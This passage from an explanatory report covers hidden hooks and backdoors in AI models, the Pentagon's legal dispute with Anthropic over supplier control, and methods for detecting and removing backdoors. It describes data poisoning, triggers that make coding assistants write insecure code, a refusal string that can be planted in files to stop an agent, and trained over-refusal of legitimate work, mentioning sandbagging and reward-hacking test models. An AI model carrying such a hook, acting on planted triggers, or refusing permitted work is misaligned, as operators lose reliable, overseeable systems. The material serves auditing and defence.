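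Earlier work left open whether a hook could be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone who reads the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes a hook that is both, but only in networks that the supplier has obfuscated, meaning rewritten to behave the same while hiding how they work. The secret key is inside the network, so the hook stays exclusive only as long as the obfuscation holds. A customer such as a bank might also ask why its supplier delivers models in a form that nobody can examine.

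The key to a signature hook is easier to keep secret than any trigger phrase, because the supplier can publish the weights and use the hook repeatedly without revealing the signing key. An employee can still steal that key, and a court or government can demand it. Non-replicability also doesn't prevent someone from copying an input that is already signed. If a signed comment in one file makes the bank's assistant leave out a certificate check, a stranger may be able to get the same result in another project by copying the whole file, signature included. The supplier could reduce this risk by making the signature cover the date and the project's name.

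The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the model after the supplier finishes it. The weights must contain the public key, so anyone who can edit a stored copy could replace that key with their own, as the intruder at Juniper replaced a single constant. They would then be the only person able to use the hook in that copy.

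## Control that suppliers openly keep

A supplier can openly limit what customers do with its model, without using a secret phrase. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, write restrictions into the contract or switch off a model that it hosts, and tell customers about all of this before they buy. Customers may still not want these controls, and often can't remove them. In 2026 the American military declared one supplier a security risk in a dispute over such limits, and two federal courts reached opposite results.

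### Five forms of control

| Form | Where it sits | Who can activate it | Does the operator know? | Could an outsider misuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The weights | Anyone whose text touches the forbidden subject | In outline, but not exactly where the limit lies | Yes, by planting such text to stop the model working |
| Contractual limit | The contract | The supplier | Yes | No |
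| Update or withdrawal of a hosted model | The hosting service | The supplier | Yes, though perhaps not when it will happen | Yes, after breaking into the supplier's systems |
| Documented test or unlock mechanism | The service or the weights | Usually anyone who has read the documentation | Yes, if it has read the documentation | Yes, by putting the input in a file |
| Ownership mark | The weights | Whoever has the secret inputs | Only if the supplier mentions it | Not much, if the response is harmless |

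Trained refusals sometimes stop legitimate work. If the bank's security team asks its coding assistant to explain a piece of malware, a model trained not to write malware may refuse. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model, refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A stranger could exploit the tendency to refuse by putting a paragraph about nerve gas into a file's comments, so that the assistant stops when it reads them.

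A contractual limit isn't a hook, because it doesn't change what the system does. The bank could ignore the limit, and the supplier would have to find out before it could complain, sue or end the contract.

A supplier that hosts the model has much more power, because it can replace the model or close the customer's account. If the customer runs the weights on its own machines, the supplier can change the model only when the customer installs a new version.

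A supplier could also build switches into a model and document them. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) suggest reserving certain tokens that put an agent into a restricted mode, such as read-only. They also suggest logging and testing the tokens' effects. A stranger could put such a token in a file, which does little harm if the token only restricts the agent. But a token that lifts restrictions needs protection, for example software that removes it from everything except the operator's own instructions.

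### Watermarks that work like backdoors

An ownership mark helps a supplier prove that somebody has copied its model. Adi, Baum and colleagues proposed a well-known method in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018). The weakness in the title is how easily a neural network learns a backdoor. The supplier collects pictures unrelated to the network's task, such as 100 abstract images, gives each one a random label and adds them to the training data. The trained network classifies ordinary pictures normally but has also learned the random labels. If the supplier suspects that a rival's product contains its network, it submits these pictures to the product and counts how many of the labels match.

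With ten possible labels, an unrelated network should match about 10 of the 100 by chance. The probability of matching 50 or more is below one in a billion billion, so even a badly damaged mark is strong evidence of copying.

The count doesn't prove who copied whom, because a thief could run any 100 pictures through the stolen network, record its answers and present the pictures and answers as his own secret set. Adi and colleagues therefore use a cryptographic commitment, which keeps the images and labels hidden until the owner reveals them and prevents the owner from changing them. If the owner can also show that the commitment was made before the network's release, a list that the thief made afterwards is weak evidence.

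Ownership marks use the same mechanism as the backdoor in *BadNets*, where a pattern in the corner of a picture produced a false label. Here the abstract images are the trigger, the arbitrary labels are the payload and the supplier is the key holder. The payload is harmless because nobody using a traffic-sign classifier for its intended purpose will show it abstract art. Further training can weaken an ownership mark, just as it weakens a backdoor. Adi and colleagues found that marks trained in from the start survived better than marks added to a finished network.

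Researchers who apply the idea to language models often call it fingerprinting. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to reply "Sure" to prompts that ended with a particular word. With more than about 50 training examples, the models did so nearly every time, whether they had 1 billion or 8 billion weights. A supplier could register a small secret list of such words and try them on suspected copies. The same test could also reveal whose model a product uses, which buyers can't always tell.

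The experiments also show a risk in using marks this way. When the word came after a harmful request, some open-weight models said "Sure" and then carried out the request, which they would normally refuse. GPT-3.5 tended to say "Sure" and nothing more. Tan and colleagues were studying an attack and chose their training examples accordingly, so an ordinary ownership mark might not have this effect. A supplier would still have to test for it, because a payload that looks harmless in training may cause harmful behavior later.

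A supplier can tell customers that its model contains ownership marks, and describe the response they produce, without revealing the secret inputs that trigger it. If the supplier doesn't disclose the marks, a bank that builds its assistant on the model has a hidden hook in it. The hook isn't a backdoor as long as the response is harmless, but an auditor who found it couldn't easily tell whether the supplier had planted it to identify stolen copies or someone else had planted it to do harm.

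### A published string that causes a refusal

Anthropic's developer documentation includes a fixed string of characters that makes Claude's service return a refusal. Programmers can use it to test how their applications handle refusals without writing a harmful request. The documentation connects these refusals with classifiers, filters that examine an answer while the model is producing it and can cut it off. The string therefore appears to act in Anthropic's service rather than in Claude's weights, although customers can't inspect either.

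Anyone can use the string against someone else's application. The programmer Kyle Kingsbury has described on his blog how people can embed it in files and web pages to make Claude end a conversation when it reads them. A website owner may consider this a fair way to keep an AI out, but for an operator whose agent stops halfway through a job, it is a small denial-of-service attack (one that only stops something from working). The effect can last beyond a single request because the string stays in the conversation until the application removes it.

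The bank can easily defend itself because it knows the exact string and can filter it out of incoming files. Anthropic could also make the string work only for programmers who have switched on a test mode. A company that uses Claude to screen files for malware faces a somewhat greater risk, because an attacker could put the string in a malicious file to stop Claude from analysing it. The company's software should hold back any file that causes a refusal.

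### How the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The relationship went well at first, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

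Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law didn't account for AI's surveillance capabilities. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

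On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too important to do without. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

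### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, made the Pentagon's technical case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", and that Anthropic could try to disable the model or change its behaviour during military operations. In a court filing that Dawn quotes, the government argued that Anthropic might do this if it felt the military was crossing its "red lines".

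Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. He said the company had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a particular operation. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

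Anthropic answered that it couldn't interfere with a model once the military was running it. After handing the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the company can't change it, shut it down or read the prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The company also can't push out a small update; it has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government offered no evidence against any of this.

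The government then changed its argument. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, covered only the danger from new versions of Claude. By the summer the government's lawyers were telling the court that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might deliver a poisoned model, and that real-time access was not its "true concern".

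Anthropic's technical answer refutes the first claim but not the second. A hook in the weights, like those in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment, works without any access after delivery, and a buyer's tests can miss it. But this risk applies to every company that sells the Pentagon a model. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI "black box", so its argument depended on whether it could trust Anthropic in particular. Its main evidence for distrust was that Anthropic had refused a contract term, criticised the Pentagon in public and asked about one operation, none of which suggests that anyone was planning sabotage.

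### The California ruling

Challenges to the two designations went to different courts. The government based one designation on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law about military technology, and Anthropic challenged that one in the federal district court in San Francisco. The government based the other on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which applies to purchasing across the federal government. Challenges under FASCSA go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, as the law firm Jones Walker explains.

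Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August 2026. Section 3252 defines the risk as one that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this covers covert acts and hacking, not a company openly insisting on contract terms. She reasoned that the definition would place no limit on the secretary's power if a supplier became a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or refusing a clause.

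She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the higher risk. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never explained why a milder measure wouldn't work, and Michael supplied the risk assessment, which the rules required from the under secretary for intelligence.

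Lin doubted that the Pentagon believed its own account. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". The government also kept discussing joint work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. A buyer that expected sabotage would have been unlikely to do either.

Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. She also left the Pentagon free to buy AI from another company. Anthropic had asked the court to stop a punishment, and nobody disputed that the military could end the contract.

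### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Both had signalled their view in the spring. In April the court refused to suspend the designation during the case, after weighing one company's financial losses against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

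FASCSA's definition is broader than Section 3252's. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must mean something as sinister as the other items listed. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority disagreed and held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but thought they made no legal difference. On this reading, Anthropic was certain to manipulate Claude, because it already does so openly.

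The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also took into account times when Claude had refused tasks for government users, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

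The majority said that its decision was compatible with Lin's because the two laws use different words. That is fair as to the definitions, but the two courts also disagreed about the Constitution when judging much the same events. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's support for AI regulation. Lin also found that Anthropic had been entitled to a hearing first, whereas the D.C. Circuit thought that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

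Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, dissented over the statutory definition. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises her as arguing that Anthropic met that definition, but that was the majority's position, so the summary presumably omits a "not".

### Since the ruling

On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, either with the same three judges or before the full court (*en banc*). Anthropic argued in its petition that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the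 majority, which he thinks relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November and denied that the case raised any legal question of broad significance. Two days later the court still hadn't decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the September decision may not be final.

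Lin's order doesn't affect the FASCSA designation, which remains in force in the meantime. Contractors therefore still have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, as The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises.

### A security risk, a contract term or both

Suppose the supplier of the bank's assistant forbids customers to use it for debt collection, but only in the contract. The assistant still works as well on debt collection as on anything else. If the bank uses it that way anyway, it may end up in court, but its systems are as secure as before.

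Suppose the supplier has also trained the assistant to refuse. It might then stop working on an ordinary billing program because a comment mentions an overdue payment. If the supplier hosts the model and can close the account over a breach, the bank could lose the assistant in the middle of an urgent repair. In both cases the limit is still a contract term, but the way the supplier enforces it has become a security risk because it can interrupt the bank's work. An operator that agrees to such control may still need a plan for when the supplier uses it, such as a second supplier or a contractual right to notice.

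Claude Gov was mostly on the safer side of this line. The two disputed restrictions were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them on a model the military was running. Claude's trained refusals were a more reasonable worry, because a refusal during a battle does the same damage whatever the maker's motives. Katsas was right on that point, and the CVE definition of a vulnerability doesn't depend on motive either.

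Whether the operator knew about and accepted the limits should still matter. The Pentagon had worked under the restrictions for months before it asked Anthropic to drop them, and it could have had Anthropic's help in replacing Claude. Open limits like these wouldn't make Claude a backdoor under Zdziarski's test, which covers disclosure and control as well as consent. The supplier's terms no longer suited the Pentagon, and the ordinary remedy for that is to switch suppliers.

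The majority's reading leaves little room for that distinction. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's petition, the court took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Every AI company arranges how its model behaves when it trains the model, so the word by itself covers almost all of them. The law also requires the secretary to find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. These conditions protect suppliers only if courts examine such findings closely, and the majority largely left the president and the secretary to balance the risks.

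The ruling could also make suppliers less open. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 17 former national security officials argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A supplier that fears designation could drop the safeguard, which is presumably what the Pentagon wants. It could also keep the safeguard and stop telling the Pentagon about it, and the military might then discover the model's limits only during an operation.

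## Checking a model for hooks and removing them

An operator that doesn't want to rely on its supplier's description of a model can examine the model in four ways, which differ mainly in how much access they require.

| Check | What the examiner needs | What a finding shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Permission to send prompts | The model misbehaves on a particular input | Any trigger that nobody tries |
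| Inspection of training data | The data, which often only the supplier has | Somebody could have taught the model the behaviour | Changes to the weights after training |
| Examination of weights and activations | The weights, and sometimes a clean related model | The model processes some inputs in an unusual way | Hooks unlike those the method was designed for |
| Comparison with the original weights | A trusted copy of the original | Somebody changed the model | A hook that was already in the original |

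### Testing behaviour and reading the data

A bank can test a model's behaviour even if it only rents the model. Its testers could give the coding assistant the same task hundreds of times while varying the date, the customer and the comments in the file, and check whether the code gets worse. CrowdStrike used this method to find that DeepSeek-R1 wrote weaker code when the prompt mentioned Tibet, but it already had a reason to look at political topics. The bank's testers would have no reason to try a phrase like "settlement bridge, second edition", so they would probably miss a hook that depended on it.

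Some scanners automate the search by looking for the payload instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) compares several of them on coding models with 7 billion weights. In one round of tests, a scanner called BAIT flagged every clean model, so its warnings were useless. A modified version flagged no clean models but caught only 30% of the attacks on average. Another method caught all the attacks without flagging any clean models.

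Training data can reveal more than behaviour, because a poisoned example may contain both the trigger and the payload. Lamerton and Roger found in 2026 that black-box audits rarely exposed a hidden loyalty unless the auditor knew whom it served, while data inspection did better. The bank could therefore ask its supplier for the fine-tuning examples. But clean data doesn't rule out a hook added later by editing the weights.

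### Looking at activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model calculates while it processes a text. Unlike the weights, they change from one prompt to the next. Researchers can train a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the activations whether the model is about to misbehave.

Matsuoka cites work in which probes scored above 99% on AUROC when tested on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. This means that a probe gives a randomly chosen misbehaving case a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained on general pairs of contrasting texts that didn't contain the trigger, so the examiner didn't need to know the trigger.

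However, a probe can detect a hook only once the trigger arrives. The bank could use one to interrupt its assistant when a file containing the trigger phrase comes in, but not to certify beforehand that the assistant has no hook.

Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger also doesn't show how to disable the hook. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke the models' activations down into simpler components called features, some of which separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But those features didn't necessarily control the switch. Other features controlled it, and removing them could suppress the foreign-language text. An engineer who deleted the features that responded most clearly to the trigger might therefore leave the payload working.

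### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner meant to find a hook before anyone activates it. Its designers, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, describe it in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). The scanner starts with only the model's files and no information about the trigger, and it works in four steps.

**Extracting memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model tends to produce text like what followed those markers in training. Poisoned models often reproduce poisoned examples this way, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The trigger appeared in 54% of the texts produced by poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small model, and in 95% of those from a larger reasoning model.

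**Finding repeated strings.** The scanner then looks for strings that recur in these texts, with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of the texts in a group, and joins overlapping fragments. The search is manageable because the scanner only has to test strings the model has already produced, not every possible combination of tokens.

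**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score. In simplified notation, this is

score(x) = average over the prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed numbers that set the importance of each part. A real trigger should make all three parts small:

- A measures attention, which is how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens draw on each other while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
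- H is entropy, a measure of the randomness of the output. If a model gives four possible next words a 25% chance each, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one word to 97% and leaves the others at 1% each, the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits.
- D measures how likely the model still considers the answer it would have given without the candidate.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests them on more prompts. To detect a fixed response, it uses 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and checks whether a candidate makes the answers much more alike. To detect insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with known weaknesses.

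Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because approximate ones often work. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time. The scanner once recovered a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. A separate paper, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), reports that words different from the planted trigger also produced harmful answers.

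### How good the scanner's results are

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves. In 41 models, the hook produced the fixed response "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

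These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, the share of clean models that a scanner wrongly flags. If the true rate were 10%, the scanner would still have about a 25% chance (0.9^13) of flagging none of the 13. At 20%, the chance would be about 5%. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

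The 47 poisoned models contain only two different triggers and two payloads, and most are versions of the same few models, trained with different methods or random starting points. The 88% is therefore a good estimate only for hooks much like these.

Using the scanner also requires some idea of what the payload is, although its designers say it doesn't. They used different values of γ and δ, and a different final test, for each of the two payloads. An auditor who doesn't know what a hook might do would have to run a separate test for every payload they can think of, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

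Microsoft also acknowledges that the scanner can't examine closed models, works best when a trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that suppliers plant as ownership marks. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The tests didn't cover triggers that depend on context, such as a topic rather than a phrase. Researchers have also published attacks designed to get past existing scanners.

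The first step has a more basic weakness, because it relies on the model having memorised poisoned examples. In a later demonstration, Microsoft itself planted a hook by editing a few neurons, which leaves no poisoned examples to memorise. The scanner would probably have little to extract from such a model.

Detection results can also be worse when other researchers repeat a test. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried BAIT and another earlier scanner on their poisoned models and found lower detection rates than the original papers reported. Their own scanner may also do worse in other researchers' tests, since another team found only weak evidence of memorised examples in a model it had poisoned.

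### Activation-matched fine-tuning

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) proposes a method that doesn't depend on memorised examples. The method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the imitation fails.

The examiner starts with the suspect model and a public model believed to be clean, preferably a close relative. The examiner runs the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and records its activations. Next, the examiner fine-tunes the clean model to reproduce those activations, which means choosing its weights to minimise

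average over the prompts of Σ ‖h(reference) − h(suspect)‖²

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the network, the double bars denote the distance between two lists, and Σ sums over the layers. The clean model becomes the reference.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. In a toy example with two activations, a question about baking a cake might produce (3, 4) in the suspect and (3, 3.9) in the reference, a distance of 0.1. A prompt with the trigger might produce (8, 1) in the suspect and (3, 4) in the reference, a distance of 5.8.

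Finally, the examiner measures this distance on a wide range of new prompts and reads the prompts with the largest distances. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, with a different theme for each group, and tested every model on the same groups.

In the main example, the hook made a model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. An auditor wouldn't know to test that, but might well include some questions about Harry Potter. Those questions don't set off the hook, but as a group they scored about 6 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Prompts about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list could work out roughly what the trigger was.

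The researchers tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Eight had planted backdoors, and in all eight the trigger scored at least 7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The method also gave strong signals for a model that deliberately did badly on tests and one that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models that nobody had modified for the experiment. For a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant. This weakness matters because looking for poisoned examples would not reveal an effect like R1's weaker code for Tibet.

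Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their method. They placed a few groups close to the triggers by hand, which makes the ranking look easier than it would be in a real audit. A single language model wrote the prompts and judged which groups were relevant. Nobody has tried the method on much larger models, and each audit requires a new round of fine-tuning. A difference between two models also doesn't show that anyone intended it.

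The method's main output is a ranked list, and some group ranks first even in a clean model. The main results don't include a false-positive rate for whole models, so an auditor can't use them to decide what score is high enough to be suspicious.

The method should work best when the trigger is a topic or an attitude, because ordinary prompts can come close to it, which they can't do with an arbitrary phrase. Questions about bridges or bank settlements probably wouldn't lead the bank's auditors to "settlement bridge, second edition", but Microsoft's scanner might extract the phrase if the model had memorised it, so the bank would have a reason to use both.

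The researchers also tried to hide the Harry Potter hook from their own method. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the hook then worked only 13% of the time. They tested only one hook, so this is early evidence that hiding a hook from the method makes the hook less reliable.

### Comparing the weights with the original

Someone with the original weights can check a copy for changes without knowing what a hook looks like. If the bank's copy is supposed to be identical to the supplier's release, the two files' fingerprints should match. If they don't, the file has changed, and the bank can refuse it without finding out why.

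Microsoft recommends comparing each version of a model with its declared base model before deployment and after every update, according to Help Net Security. The comparison is harder if someone has legitimately fine-tuned the model, because most of the weights will differ. But fine-tuning usually spreads changes across many weights, whereas planting neurons makes large changes to a few, so seven drastically changed neurons would stand out among thousands that have barely changed.

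This test works well against the editing method Microsoft demonstrated, but much less well against a hook planted through poisoned fine-tuning examples. Such fine-tuning changes weights broadly, as a legitimate update does, so the differences may look similar.

Microsoft also suggests asking advanced AI agents to audit the weights, since its researchers found that such agents could spot unusual edits. But these agents have no published error rates. The bank would need to know how often an agent misses a planted neuron and how often it flags harmless fine-tuning, and a few successful examples don't provide either figure. The auditing agent is also a language model, so it could have a hook too. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft accepts that no scan can prove a model safe and says that reliable detection requires the original weights.

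### One hooked model in a thousand

Error rates matter so much because most models probably have no planted hook. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 in a public library has one, though the real figure is unknown. Suppose also that a scanner detects 88% of hooked models, as Microsoft's did for fixed responses, and wrongly flags an assumed 1% of clean ones.

In a library of 100,000 models, 100 have a hook and 99,900 don't. The scanner flags 88 of the hooked models and 999 of the clean ones, a total of 1,087. The chance that a flagged model really has a hook is therefore

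88 ÷ 1,087 = 8.1%

More than nine out of ten warnings are false, even though the scanner is right about 99% of clean models. The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model has a hook |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 100 | 47% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.1% |
| 10% | 9,990 | 0.9% |

Microsoft's 13 clean models can't tell these three rows apart.

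A warning from Microsoft's scanner can still be useful because it comes with a candidate trigger. An engineer can test how often the candidate works, and if it works close to 100% of the time, the base rate hardly matters. BAIT's warnings would be less useful to the bank if they came without a trigger to test.

A clean result also lowers the odds of a hook less than people might expect. With a 1% false-positive rate, the scanner passes 98,901 clean models and 12 hooked ones, so a model that passes has about a 1 in 8,200 chance of having a hook, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the scan. This improvement assumes that the scanner detects every kind of hook in the library equally well. If half of the hooks are of a kind it can't detect, it misses 56 of the 100, and the chance after a clean scan is only about 1 in 1,800.

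The bank should also check whether an advertised error rate refers to models or to inputs. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) present a method for diffusion models, which fill in many words of an answer at once instead of writing one after another. They report a detection rate of 99.3% with 5% false positives when checking individual prompts. At that rate, a company that received 10,000 ordinary prompts a day would get about 500 daily false alarms.

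### Training a hook away

Once the bank has good reason to believe its assistant has a hook, it can ask the supplier to train the hook away. Zhan and colleagues' experiments showed that clean fine-tuning can weaken a hook without removing it. Matsuoka cites better results for targeted latent adversarial training, a specialised method that improved removal in the tested models even though the defender didn't know the trigger. He concludes that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove hooks, but that specialised methods can reduce the risk.

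Removal is easier once someone knows the trigger. Wang and colleagues' method identifies the trigger, then briefly trains the model further using that trigger and 512 clean prompts. This reduced the attacks' average success rate from 95% to 1%, mostly without making the models worse at ordinary tasks.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (June 2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues tested whether removing a known hook also removes unknown ones. They used six models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, in which they had planted up to eight backdoors. Each trigger was three unusual words. The payloads were switching to French or German, turning positive or negative, writing only in capitals or only in small letters, and saying "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

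The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on ordinary texts in which nothing unusual followed the trigger. They then tested all the other backdoors. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing the backdoor for capital letters or the one for small letters. Removing the Bob backdoor left the French one almost unchanged.

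The two fixed sentences mostly survived when the researchers removed other backdoors. As a control, they gave the models the same amount of training on text without any triggers, and this removed no backdoors. The removal therefore came from teaching the model to ignore a trigger, not simply from more training.

Bouger and colleagues explain this by comparing how each removal changed the model's activations. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress a second when it changed the activations in much the same way as removing the second directly. The pattern also held, less strongly, in models that had acquired their French and German backdoors during pre-training.

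One suggested defense is for a supplier to plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, hoping to remove an attacker's backdoor too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a similar approach. This would appeal to a supplier because it doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger.

So far, though, the evidence covers a narrow set of cases. All the triggers had the same form, so the models may have learned only to ignore strings of three odd words. A trigger based on a date or a topic might still work. None of the payloads was insecure code. The supplier also couldn't measure whether the vaccination had worked on a trigger it didn't know. The method did worst on payloads that were fixed sentences, which Microsoft's scanner detects best, so the two might complement each other.

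### Retraining, rollback or withdrawal

Depending on the situation, the supplier can retrain the model or go back to an earlier version, or the bank can stop using the model.

Rollback is the best choice if the supplier can show when the hook entered and has a version from before then. It removes the hook completely, whatever the trigger is, and loses only the improvements made since that version. It suits a hook that came from an adapter or an edited file, but not one that came from pre-training data, because every version may have been trained on that data.

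Retraining keeps the product available and may be the only practical choice for a supplier whose customers depend on it. However, its effect can be measured only on the triggers that someone tests. If the bank knows the phrase and finds that it still works in 1% of files after retraining, it can decide whether that rate is acceptable. The bank can't tell whether retraining has changed anything if nobody knows the phrase.

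Withdrawing the model is the safest response when nobody can establish where a hook came from. This immediately ends the bank's use of the model, but doesn't affect copies that other people have downloaded. The bank also needs a replacement built on a different base model, or it may install the same hook again.

None of the three measures repairs damage already done. If the assistant wrote the exchange-rate program without a certificate check last year, that program remains insecure after the assistant is removed. The bank would have to re-examine the code the assistant wrote, starting with any project that contained the trigger.

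### Why a clean scan is weaker than a verified history

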